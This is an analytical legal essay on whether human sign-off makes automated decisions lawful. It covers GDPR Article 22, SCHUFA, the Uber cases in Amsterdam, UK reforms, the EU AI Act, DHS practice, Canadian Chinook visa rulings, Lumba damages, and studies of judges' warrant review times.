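Suppose two police forces in an EU country use the same program to decide which people on bail must report to a station every day. The first force lets the program decide, so it needs a law that authorises this, and anyone selected can ask for a human to intervene. The second force has an officer confirm each result. If the officer really considers each case, the force needs no such law, and the person has already had the human attention that Article 11 would have secured.

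A token confirmation takes much less work than a real one, but the person on bail sees a signed notice either way. The force decides for itself which kind of process it runs, and it has every reason to describe the officer's part generously. If the description is wrong, the legal protections still apply, but the person has no obvious way of knowing that. Even when the description is right, a gap remains for decisions in which a person takes part but relies heavily on the machine. Huq wants the duty to inquire to fill that gap.

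Dutch tax officials have had a similar incentive. In October 2024, the country's data-protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), advised that public bodies could use automated risk selection without specific legislation if they first examined the risk of discrimination and a meaningful human intervention followed the selection. A parliamentary answer, Tweede Kamer (2025), records the further conditions that officials may use the selection only to decide whether to take steps such as asking questions or gathering information, and that nothing may happen to the person until someone has handled the case manually.

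Ministers repeated the regulator's conclusion in a letter to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament, and took the view that the human step removed the need for a statute. But someone still had to check that officials were doing what the advice assumed. In August 2025, the regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, pressed the tax authority to plan tests of its selection tools against Article 22 in *Verzoek tot het maken van een plan* (2025).

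### Two reviewers in Kraków

Four drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it accused them of fraud and deactivated their accounts. Uber's software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two employees on a specialist risk team then had to agree before the company deactivated an account. Under internal protocols, they had to consider facts besides the software's findings. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court accepted that this was meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision-making Uber*.

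The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed on 4 April 2023 in the case of three of the drivers. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the outcome. The court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, adds that the notices described the alleged fraud only in general terms, and that the court noted that the team was in Kraków, Poland. The court concluded that the human involvement was not "much more than a purely symbolic act".

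Uber's procedure used specialists and written protocols and required both reviewers to agree. Many police forces could not describe a stronger one. It failed because Uber could not describe what the reviewers had done with these three files. The reviewers' location in Kraków was probably the weakest point against them, since a person can read a file carefully from anywhere. But distance makes contact with the driver less likely, and whether the reviewers had such contact seems to have decided the case.

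The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, which the court thought made real human intervention sufficiently plausible. An interview does not prove that the interviewer had an open mind, but it does at least give the person a chance to mention something the software never received.

On the same day, the court decided a case against Ola, a rival taxi app. The drivers wanted information about a "fraud probability score", an "earning profile" and how Ola allocated journeys, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Biber reports that in its three judgments, the court treated several processes at the two companies as automated decisions, including assigning rides, rating drivers and calculating fraud scores. Each of these can affect what a driver earns, though none looks much like a formal decision. Two years earlier, the lower court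 had ordered Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision, the first time a Dutch court had recognised the right to such an explanation (van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021)).

In August 2026, the Dutch regulator fined Uber €824,990,000 because, between 2018 and 2022, its software had deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings without any human review. *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at about 46% of the maximum. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

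Some of those deactivations were only temporary. The French regulator, CNIL, reports in *Automated decisions* that its Dutch counterpart still classed them as automated decisions because of the "complete absence of human intervention". If the courts uphold that view, it could matter for detention. Someone kept behind a locked gate or held briefly while an officer comes to check a match is already being held, even if the authority argues that this is only a preliminary step. On the Dutch regulator's reasoning, a later review would not change the fact that the first decision was automated.

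### When the score is the decision

In the Uber case, the court looked at what the last people in the process had done. The EU Court of Justice took another approach in SCHUFA (C-634/21), decided on 7 December 2023. SCHUFA is a German company that scores people's creditworthiness. An applicant with a negative score asked how the company had reached it, and SCHUFA described only the basics and treated the rest as a trade secret.

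Under SCHUFA's position, an applicant rejected by a bank might get no useful explanation from either company. SCHUFA could say that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The bank could say that a human employee had made the decision and that it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the number.

The court held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make a contract. A Dutch parliamentary paper, Eerste Kamer (2025), states that Article 22 can therefore apply even when a human takes the final decision. The court's adviser, Advocate General Pikamäe, had reasoned that a score can settle the matter in advance and leave the bank's own step with a "purely formal character".

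SCHUFA makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by adding a person at the end of the process. A bank employee may be competent, have enough time and be free to disagree with the score, yet refuse nearly everyone with a low score because that is the bank's practice. A court following the Uber judgment would examine the employee's work on the file, while a court following SCHUFA would examine how much the result depended on the score.

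It is not clear how much a lender must rely on a score to count as drawing strongly on it. Refusing 95 of every 100 people with a low score would not by itself show strong reliance, because the same missed payments might have produced both the score and the refusal. A better test is whether the lender also refuses people whose score is poor but whose other evidence is good. If it does, the score is probably the main reason for those refusals.

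The EU Court of Justice later held, in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, that an organisation must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. If the organisation claims a trade secret, it must put the claim before the competent authority or court and cannot use it to refuse an answer. An Austrian court applied the ruling three months later and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information. Eric Loomis, whose COMPAS score came from a secret formula, had no comparable right in Wisconsin.

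### What follows for a police risk score

In SCHUFA, the court interpreted the GDPR, but Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive uses the same phrase, "a decision based solely on automated processing", and serves much the same purpose. A court could well read it the same way. Suppose a central unit scores everyone in custody and officers detain almost everyone in the high band. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score would be the decision even if a custody officer signed off on each detention, and Article 11 would prohibit it unless a law authorised it and provided safeguards.

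There is an argument against extending SCHUFA this far. The court wanted to prevent a gap in responsibility between two companies, whereas a police force that runs its own tool cannot pass responsibility to anyone else. A score also usually reaches an officer with other evidence, such as the arrest record and what the suspect's lawyer has said. A court might prefer to ask directly whether the officer thought about the case. The objection is much weaker if a company or another agency supplies the score and the officer cannot explain it, because the officer is then in a similar position to the bank in SCHUFA.

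Austria's Supreme Administrative Court extended the reasoning to a public body in December 2023. The national employment service used a program to sort jobseekers by their chances of finding work, and its advisers had the final say. The court held that the sorting itself could be an automated decision if the advisers' choices depended decisively on it.

A score that only determines whose file an official opens first is easier to defend, as the Dutch advice on tax shows, but it can still affect people. SyRI was a Dutch government system that linked official records and produced reports on people worth investigating for fraud. In 2020, the Hague District Court accepted that such a report had a significant effect on the person's private life. It did not decide whether Article 22 applied, because it found that the legislation behind SyRI already violated the right to private life by revealing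 too little about how the system worked.

Italian judges have set a limit that does not depend on Article 22. In 2019, after software placed thousands of teachers in the wrong posts, an administrative court in Lazio held that automation in public administration may play only "a merely auxiliary and instrumental role". On that view, a human must really make the decision, and a public body cannot automate it fully, even if it offers safeguards.

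European regulators, and Pikamäe in SCHUFA, read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person complains. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to change that in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which would recast the article as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. It would also let companies rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the same decision. Article 22 was still unchanged when Rijo described it in October 2026. The proposal does not amend the Law Enforcement Directive, so the police rule would stay as it is.

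### The British version

The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has now replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of its own version of the GDPR. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* notes that these apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive. The ICO describes the change as a move from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision-making guidance and sets expectations for*.

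Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying that definition must consider how far profiling produced the decision, which leaves room for an argument like the one in SCHUFA. Article 22B keeps tight restrictions on decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under the safeguards in Article 22C, the organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement, subject to Parliament's approval. They could rule out token reviews, or declare that a fairly limited review is enough.

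Sections 50A to 50D of the Data Protection Act 2018 follow the same pattern for the police. Previously, police could make a solely automated decision with serious adverse effects only if the law required or authorised it. Now they generally may if they apply the safeguards, unless the decision involves sensitive data. The facial template behind an identity match is sensitive data, so the stricter rule covers it. A risk score calculated from someone's age and arrests usually is not, although a decision based on it can equally keep that person in a cell.

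Police can also withhold the safeguards where necessary, for example to avoid prejudicing an investigation. The decision must then be reconsidered, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable, so the human judgment comes after the decision has taken effect.

None of this allows a computer to make the decision that section 38 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act gives to the custody officer. An officer who approves every "high" result without reading it may therefore break both sets of rules. Even if the force gave the detained man every safeguard in section 50C, his detention would be unlawful if the officer had not made the decision.

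### How regulators recognise meaningful involvement

According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, the critical question is whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. The ICO developed this point by examining employers that used automated recruitment tools. Most of them thought the tools only supported human decisions, but the evidence often suggested otherwise.

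One of the ICO's case studies describes a tool that marks each applicant red, amber or green. The manager can see all their answers and has been trained to review every score, but studies the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button each time.

The same thing could easily happen in a custody suite, where an officer might think hard about people in the medium band but detain everyone in the high band after a glance. On the ICO's reasoning, the officer's care over the medium band doesn't count as meaningful involvement in the high-band decisions, because involvement has to be meaningful in each person's case. It also isn't enough that experts designed the tool or that a chief constable approved the cut-off for "high". The ICO points out that design work happens long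 before anyone decides about a particular person.

The ICO lets employers choose between involving a human meaningfully, which takes the decision outside the rules on automated decisions, and automating it openly with the required safeguards. Open automation may be better for a rejected job candidate, who at least learns that a machine made the decision. It is not available where a statute reserves the decision to an officer, judge or doctor.

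The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) has been a draft since 31 March. Hogan Lovells reported that the final version was due in the summer, but on 13 November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". A statutory code of practice will come later. The ICO was collecting evidence on AI agents for it until 20 November, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026). The draft guidance deals only with the UK GDPR and refers police to a separate guide.

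The Dutch regulator finished its guidance in July 2025 (announced in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Better decision-making with AI*, 2025). The guidance covers Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive as well as the GDPR. The consultation draft, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025), discusses the reviewer's working conditions in more detail than the ICO's account does.

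- **Information.** Reviewers need access to everything relevant, including what the person tells them. If they have no room to consider facts that the program did not use, the decision may still count as solely automated. An empty address field may look like fraud to a program, for example, when the person has a protected address.
- **Competence.** Reviewers should have at least a general understanding of how the program reaches its results. The regulator also suggests asking whether they could make the decision without it.
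- **Time.** No fixed number of minutes is right for every decision. Daily targets are a warning sign, because they reward reviewers for agreeing quickly.
- **Authority.** A formal power to overrule the program is not enough if reviewers fear punishment for using it. In one example, a manager sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never learned how to correct it.

The regulator adds that the order in which reviewers see information matters, because a reviewer who first sees a red score or the words "potential fraudster" tends to interpret the rest of the file accordingly. One remedy is to have reviewers decide some cases before the program shows its answer. The regulator also accepts that human reviewers have their own prejudices and may distrust a program that is more accurate than they are. Its questions are not a checklist, and an organisation could answer most of them well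 even if its reviewer never thinks about the cases.

### The AI Act keeps its duties in place

The protections in the EU's AI Act usually still apply when a person is added to the decision. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and normally keep its logs for at least six months.

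Article 14(5) of the Act sets a special rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. The organisation may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. In Porcha Woodruff's case in Detroit, an analyst and a manager approved an investigator's choice. Under the EU rule, that would probably be enough only if two of them had each compared the faces, since a manager who only sees that a colleague is satisfied has not separately verified the match.

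The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A wrong match is most likely to get someone detained in these areas. A law has to provide for the exception, so a police force cannot skip the check merely because it is inconvenient.

Article 26(10) adds a safeguard when police search recorded footage for a face. They generally need authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, within 48 hours at the latest, though not for the initial identification of a suspect from objective facts linked to the crime. They also may not base a decision with adverse legal effects solely on the search result. Because this rule also uses the word "solely", a token check could create the same problem as under Article 22.

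Human involvement also matters under Article 5 of the Act, which forbids systems that assess the risk of someone committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The ban does not cover tools that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, provided that assessment is already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. This exception is better than one that requires only human involvement, because an officer cannot satisfy it just by signing off.

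Some systems fall outside the high-risk category because they do only preparatory or narrow procedural work. A program that sorts incoming documents might qualify. A system listed as high-risk that profiles people always stays in the category, so an authority cannot remove a personal risk score from it by calling the score advice. Article 86 also gives people a right to an explanation of the system's role in many decisions that significantly affect them, even when a human makes the decision.

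The ban on crime prediction has applied since February 2025. The 2024 Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone those duties until 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and migration. On that timetable, someone detained by police in the EU in 2026 cannot yet rely on Article 14 or Article 26.

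### Homeland Security and the "principal basis"

The US federal government has no general equivalent of Article 22. Its agencies follow Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) explains that the memo imposes minimum safeguards on "high-impact" AI. Agencies must assess its effects on privacy and civil rights, train staff properly and give people a chance to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements.

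AI is high-impact if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes ICE and the border agency, has listed several tools as not high-impact, even though the memo presumes that they are. According to Froude, DHS reasons that its staff do not fully rely on the tools' outputs when making decisions.

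One of these tools is a surveillance tower that scans the border, identifies moving objects that are likely to be people and alerts agents. DHS says, in an explanation Froude quotes, that the AI only signals the presence of something it has learned to recognise. This is partly convincing, because an alert that somebody is walking through the desert doesn't show whether they have broken the law, and agents who go there can look for themselves. If every tool that directs officials where to look were high-impact, the label would cover so much that agencies might stop taking it seriously.

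Froude, a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward who was writing in a personal capacity, replies that agents cannot watch the whole border and depend on the tower to select what they see, so the alert determines where armed officers go. She adds that even an encounter without an arrest can seriously affect a migrant. She also argues more generally that people cannot disregard an output once they have seen it, so their later judgment is never fully independent of it.

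Her general argument is too broad. If any influence made an output a principal basis, the word "principal" would add nothing. But DHS's reported reasoning is also hard to reconcile with the memo. Officials can rely heavily on an output without relying on it fully, and "a principal basis" allows for more than one. A better test would be what the agents would have done without the output. Without the tower's alert, they often would not have gone to that place, so the alert looks like a principal basis for sending them. It is much less clearly a principal basis for an arrest, which should depend on what they find. The dispute then depends on whether the encounter itself has a significant effect.

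DHS has a weaker case where the output bears directly on the ground for arrest. If an officer treats a Mobile Fortify match as settling someone's immigration status, the match is more than an alert, even though a human made the arrest. Other critics object to the department's record as a whole. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the administration's minimal transparency standards.

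### What each regime asks of the human

| Regime | What the human has to do | Effect of real human involvement |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Take a meaningful part before the decision takes effect, with the power and competence to change it | The article no longer applies, unless the score itself counts as the decision |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Much the same; courts may also apply SCHUFA | The police no longer need a law authorising automated decisions |
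| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Be meaningfully involved in each person's case | The Article 22C safeguards no longer apply |
| UK Data Protection Act, sections 50A to 50D | The same, or reconsider the decision promptly if police withheld the safeguards | The section 50C safeguards no longer apply |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Understand and monitor the system, and be able to override or stop it; two people must separately verify some biometric matches | The duties continue |
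| US Memorandum M-25-21 | Oversee high-impact systems with adequate training | Disputed: DHS argues that human review can keep a tool out of the high-impact category |

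## Recording the decision and defending it in court

A detained person who believes that nobody really considered their case has to persuade a court about what the signer was thinking. The best evidence is usually what the signer wrote at the time.

### What to write, and when

English law has no general duty to give reasons, as Sales notes, but statutes often impose one, and courts usually do where a decision resembles a judge's or fairness requires it. In Doody, the leading case, life prisoners wanted to know the Home Secretary's reasons for setting their minimum terms. The House of Lords held that he had to show "how his mind is working". Without reasons, a prisoner cannot tell whether the minister made a mistake that a court could correct.

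Section 38 requires the custody officer to record the grounds promptly, which matters because judges distrust reasons given after a complaint. Sales explains the worry that even honest officials will rework their reasons to meet a challenge. An official who had to give reasons at the time of the decision cannot ordinarily add to or change them later, particularly if no record from that time supports the new version.

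Canadian judges take a similar view. In the Federal Court's *Akbar Pour Shandiz v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2026), an officer had refused a study permit without mentioning the applicant's six-page study plan. At the hearing, the government's lawyer suggested that the plan may have been too vague. Justice Thorne accepted that this could have been a valid reason, but he set the refusal aside because the officer had not given it.

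Courts have sometimes accepted later explanations where the official gave no reasons at the time. Sales thinks this flexibility could suit automated systems, which may lose their speed if they have to give reasons on the spot. But he wants judges to examine such explanations carefully, especially if the official accountable for the system cannot explain its result. This flexibility should not help a signer who was supposed to make the decision personally, because a sergeant who has just decided to hold a man can write down his reasons immediately, even if an engineer may need weeks to work out why a program produced a score.

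### Why an empty signature is hard to prove

Courts generally presume that officials did their jobs properly unless there is evidence otherwise. American law makes that evidence particularly hard to get. The dispute over livestock agents' charges in Kansas City, which produced the rule that "the one who decides must hear", returned to the US Supreme Court in United States v Morgan (1941). By then, the agents' lawyers had questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the record and whom he had consulted. Justice Frankfurter wrote that this should never have happened. Lawyers may not question judges about how they reached their judgments, and he thought administrators deserved the same respect.

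So the agents could win by proving that the Secretary had not considered the evidence, but they could not question him about it. The rule makes sense because officials who faced questioning over every decision would have little time for their work, and people are not very reliable witnesses to their own reasoning. But in Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe (1971), the Court allowed such questioning if there was a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and said it might be the only way to review a decision effectively when officials had made no formal findings. An American official who writes proper reasons at the time is therefore less likely to have to testify about them.

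English courts seldom order disclosure in judicial review. They rely instead on the public authority's duty of candour, which requires it to explain the relevant facts and its reasoning even when they harm its case. The duty works less well if the officer who clicked "approve" sincerely but wrongly remembers having thought about the decision. Sales suggests that where a claim concerns an automated decision, the duty should apply before the claim begins, because claimants need information about the system to get the court's permission to proceed. Claimants must normally file promptly, and within three months at the latest, but he would have judges extend that limit more readily in these cases.

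If a supplier claims that a system's workings are a trade secret, a court can order a confidentiality ring, which lets only named people, such as lawyers and experts, see the material. This disclosure may help to show that a tool is unreliable. To show that an officer ignored everything except the tool, a claimant is more likely to need the record of which files the officer opened.

People challenging their detention have less to prove than most claimants. In a claim for false imprisonment, the civil wrong of detaining someone without lawful authority, the claimant has to prove only that the defendant detained them. The defendant must then show that the detention was lawful (*Lumba v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, UK Supreme Court, 2011). A police force that cannot explain why it held someone should therefore lose.

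### The Canadian visa cases

Canadian judges have ruled repeatedly on whether officials properly considered visa applications that they processed with a software tool called Chinook. Chinook displays applicants' details in a spreadsheet and offers officers ready-made reasons for refusal that they can adapt. Canada's immigration department says the tool contains no AI and does not recommend decisions, according to *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026).

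In the Federal Court case *Haghshenas v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2023), an Iranian man challenged an officer's refusal to grant him a work permit to start a lift and escalator business. He argued that the decision rested on AI. Justice Brown accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, but he found that an officer had made the decision, so the use of AI was "irrelevant". He held that the test was whether the decision was fair and reasonable, and that to hold otherwise "would elevate process over substance".

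The result was sensible. The officer's notes criticised the business plan's revenue forecast, its salary for an engineer and its lack of warehouse space, so somebody had probably read the plan. But Brown's reasoning is too broad for a case about an empty signature, because the claimant in such a case disputes that the officer really made the decision. If a statute requires a particular person to decide, whether that person did so is also a question of substance.

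In the Federal Court case *Mehrara v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2024), the applicants tried to prove their suspicions by calculating how little time the officer had for their file and pointing out that her sworn statement resembled another officer's. Justice Battista called this speculation because the calculation relied on untested assumptions and a lawyer might have supplied the similar wording. He also refused to drop the presumption that an officer has considered all the evidence. The applicants could not get the Chinook material on their case because the department deleted such material every day. Battista thought this might not be the best practice.

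The Mehrara applicants still won, because Battista could see from the reasons alone that the officer had not dealt with some of the evidence. The officer had asked why a self-employed woman with a business to maintain would go abroad to study, although she had explained that the pandemic had halted her business and that she wanted the skills to run a new one.

In *Pjetracaj v. Minister of Citizenship and Immigration* (2025), Justice Go of the Federal Court confirmed that an objection to Chinook needs "clear evidence" that the tool affected the decision. Administrative Law Matters' *Reviewing the Use of Artificial Intelligence* concludes that judicial review is a poor way to find out how governments use such tools, and suggests access-to-information requests and new legislation instead.

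Judging a decision by its reasons works as long as careless officers write bad reasons. A language model can now write fluent reasons that mention every important document, and an officer could sign them without opening the file. A court that looked only at those reasons would probably uphold the decision.

The Canadian presumption also suits detention poorly. Visa applicants have no unqualified right to enter Canada, must prove that they qualify and can usually apply again. A detainee has a right to liberty, and in English law the state must justify taking it away.

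### Evidence that has worked

The Australian court in Carrascalao could rely on exact times from emails and text messages, but the Mehrara applicants had only an estimate. A log of when an officer opened each document and signed the decision would be much better evidence, though it would not prove that the officer read the documents.

Identical wording alone is weak evidence that an official failed to consider each case individually. In Safarian, which Karas and Asadi discuss, the judge accepted that officers may use stock phrases, but set the refusal aside because the reasons were illogical. In another case, described in Mondaq's *How to challenge a legal decision made with AI*, the court saw nothing wrong with similar decisions about relatives who had relied on the same documents. Repeated wording is stronger evidence when the facts differ, for example if ten custody records give the same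 reason for holding ten people with very different histories.

Gaps and mistakes in the reasons can also help someone challenge a decision. In Akbar Pour Shandiz, Thorne held that where reasons omit evidence that contradicts their conclusion, a court may infer that the officer did not review it. In November 2026, another judge of the same court sent a case back partly because a refugee board had relied on a quotation from a ruling that does not exist. According to Mach (2026), in *Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status*, the board used the quotation in deciding that a man's crime was serious enough for him to lose his refugee status. His lawyer does not think AI was involved, and the court did not need to know where the quotation came from.

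Sometimes the evidence is a pattern across many cases, like the sudden fall in releases in Velesaca, and sometimes it is an internal policy or email. In Department of Commerce v New York (2019), the US Supreme Court rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, after internal documents showed that officials had gone looking for a justification. Where there are signs of a systemic problem, Sales would require the authority to explain how its system works. He also notes that a court may draw an adverse inference when a party fails to call a witness who could explain the facts. A judge could therefore draw one against a police force that does not call a custody officer whose reasons are in dispute.

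### What a court or employer can do

A court can order the release of someone still in unlawful detention, or quash the decision to detain them. But since 2015, judges in England and Wales have had to refuse a remedy in judicial review if the outcome would very probably have been much the same without the error, unless an exceptional public interest justifies granting one.

Neither remedy is much use to a man the police hold from Saturday to Monday, because he will see a magistrate before most judicial reviews begin. He is more likely to claim damages afterwards.

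Excluding evidence matters more after an unlawful arrest or search than after a bad bail decision, which seldom produces any evidence. Under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act, a judge may exclude prosecution evidence that would make the proceedings too unfair, but an unlawful arrest does not automatically make them so. American courts exclude evidence more readily, though not always when the police relied on a database error. In Herring v United States (2009), police in Alabama arrested a man on a warrant that a neighbouring county had withdrawn five months earlier without updating its computer records. They found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court allowed the evidence because the mistake was isolated negligence, but it suggested that it might rule differently on systemic errors. By that reasoning, a court might admit evidence found after one false match that an officer honestly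 trusted, but would be more likely to exclude it if the department knew its tool was often wrong.

Employers and regulators can also discipline the signer. An officer who skimmed a file because a dozen people were waiting may need training or more colleagues. One who wrote "I have considered all the circumstances" without opening the file may have been dishonest, and a police officer can lose their job for dishonesty. If a detained person sues an American official for damages, the official may have qualified immunity.

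### Lumba and the one-pound award

Walumba Lumba and Kadian Mighty were foreign nationals who had served prison sentences in Britain, Lumba for wounding and Mighty for a drugs offence. The Home Office then detained them while it tried to deport them. Its published policy favoured release, but between 2006 and 2008 it applied a secret policy of releasing almost nobody. Officials applying a lawful policy would inevitably have detained both men because of the risk that they would abscond and reoffend.

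A majority of the Supreme Court held that the Home Office had falsely imprisoned them. Lord Dyson wrote that the law "does not permit history to be rewritten in this way". In his view, a public authority that has unlawfully used its power to detain cannot defend itself by showing that it could have used the power lawfully. Three of the nine justices dissented on this point.

The error must bear on the decision to detain. In Dyson's example, an official of a different grade from the one named in a policy makes the decision, and that error does not bear on it. Signing without reading would usually meet this test, because actually considering the case might have changed the result. The test would usually also be met where a statute, not just a policy, reserves the decision to someone else.

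However, a different majority awarded each man only £1, because neither had lost anything. Mighty had been detained for more than two years and Lumba for almost 56 months, though Lumba could still argue that his detention had gone on for too long. Three justices would have awarded more, to mark the importance of the right to liberty.

Dyson also disapproved of an earlier award in a police case, Roberts v Chief Constable of the Cheshire Constabulary (1999). Officers were required to review a man's detention at 5:25 am but did not do so until 7:45. The Court of Appeal upheld his award of £500, although a timely review would not have freed him. Lord Justice Clarke wrote, "There are rules, the police must stick to them". Under Lumba, the man would still win but would normally receive only nominal damages.

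The Court of Appeal (2018) applied the same approach to an arrest in Parker v Chief Constable of Essex. Under O'Hara, an arresting officer must personally have grounds for suspicion, and the officer who arrested Michael Parker (the entertainer Michael Barrymore) did not. According to the UK Police Law Blog, a claimant gets only nominal damages if the police could and would have arrested them lawfully had they followed the correct procedure.

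This gives police forces little financial reason to insist on real judgment. Suppose officers approve 100 detentions without reading the files. All 100 are unlawful, but the 80 people whom careful officers would also have detained would receive only £1 each, or £80 in total. Only the other 20 could expect substantial damages, and many may never find out that nobody read their file.

Dyson had reasonable grounds for this. Damages normally compensate for a loss, and he feared that extra awards to mark the importance of a right would spread to every unlawful detention or assault by the state. A court can also declare the detention unlawful and, in suitable cases, award exemplary damages. But if the law requires a human signer for accountability and dignity as well as accuracy, £1 is a very weak way to enforce those aims, and enforcement has to come mostly from discipline and routine checks.

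A force also cannot assume that it will pay only £1. The argument that the man would have been detained anyway succeeds only if an officer acting lawfully would have detained him. A "high risk" label does not establish that, and neither does the station's habit of detaining everyone in the high band, which shows only what officers would have done unlawfully. An officer who never formed a view of the man is also a poor witness to what they would have thought. Police Professional's *A cautionary tale* reports a more recent case in which a force admitted that it had not properly briefed the arresting officer but argued that he would have made the arrest anyway. The court awarded substantial damages.

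### Two records of one decision

Suppose the man at the English police station has missed his last two court hearings and told the arresting officer that he is leaving town. The custody officer decides to hold him until Monday. The two records below both describe this decision, and their details are invented.

| Subject | Inadequate record | Adequate record | Legal requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
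| Decision-maker and time | "Authorised." | "03:12. Decided by me, Sgt A, custody officer." | Section 38 reserves the decision to the custody officer; Code C requires timed entries that identify their author |
| Ground | "High risk." | "I believe he will fail to appear in court on Monday." | A ground listed in section 38 |
| Reasons for the belief | "See risk tool." | "He missed court on 4 March and 9 June. At 01:40 he told PC B that he was leaving town on Sunday for good." | Reasonable grounds |
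| AI output | "Tool: HIGH." | "The tool shows a high risk of offending within two years. It does not predict court attendance, so I gave it no weight." | Leave out irrelevant considerations; do not treat the output as binding |
| Points in his favour | Blank | "No violence on his record. He says he has a job here. PC B rang the employer, who said he resigned on Thursday." | Consider community ties and bail history, as a court deciding bail would; make reasonable inquiries |
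| Alternatives | Blank | "I considered bail with daily reporting. He will not say where he is going, so we could not find him if he stopped coming." | The officer "may" detain but does not have to |
| Telling him | "Informed." | "Written in front of him and explained. He says he was ill on both court dates." | Section 38 requires the officer to make the record in his presence, where possible, and tell him the grounds |
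| What happens next | Blank | "Day officer to check the court file for medical notes and reconsider." | Regular reviews; release if the grounds no longer apply |

The inadequate record might describe a good decision. The officer may have known about the missed hearings and thought about them for ten minutes. But if the man sues, the force will have to rely on the officer's memory, possibly years later, and a judge may suspect that the officer thought of the hearings only after the claim arrived.

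The adequate record takes a few minutes to write. Software could draft something that looks just as good, so the record's value depends partly on details that someone else can confirm, such as the call to the employer. The record also gives the man's solicitor more to challenge. If a doctor's note shows that the man was in hospital on both court dates, the solicitor can take it straight to the day officer, who will have to decide whether the man's plan to leave town is enough to keep holding him.

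## What studies show about human sign-off

A custody record is evidence about only one decision. Researchers have studied how signers behave in general by timing judges, rechecking files that courts had already approved, and comparing people who saw a machine's output with people who did not. Most of the best evidence comes from American judges deciding on bail or sentences. Custody sergeants and psychiatrists work under different pressures, so caution is needed in applying the findings to them.

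### Signing without AI

Police in Utah apply for search warrants through an electronic system that records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides it. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants?*, analysed 33,465 of judges' reviews of these applications from March 2017 to January 2020. Judges approved more than 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes and three seconds. About one approval in ten took 57 seconds or less, including the clicks needed to issue the warrant.

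Judges spent hardly any longer on long applications than on short ones. The correlation between word count and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Even a judge who read 650 words a minute would not have had time to finish many of the applications they approved. De Figueiredo and colleagues reached much the same result after allowing for standard passages, which judges may sensibly have skipped, and for requests to take blood from suspected drunk drivers, which are nearly identical to one another.

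Refusals took a median of six minutes and 54 seconds, more than twice as long as approvals. The researchers infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it and slow down only when something looks wrong. That is plausible, but the system also counts the time judges spend writing the reason for a refusal, which probably explains part of the difference.

The Utah courts dispute the study. In a statement quoted in KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026), they said that the researchers had declined to correct inaccuracies in the data and that judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant. That average is compatible with a median of three minutes, because a judge who opens an application and leaves it for hours greatly raises the average. The study's average was about nine minutes without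 17 extreme cases and nearly 23 minutes with them.

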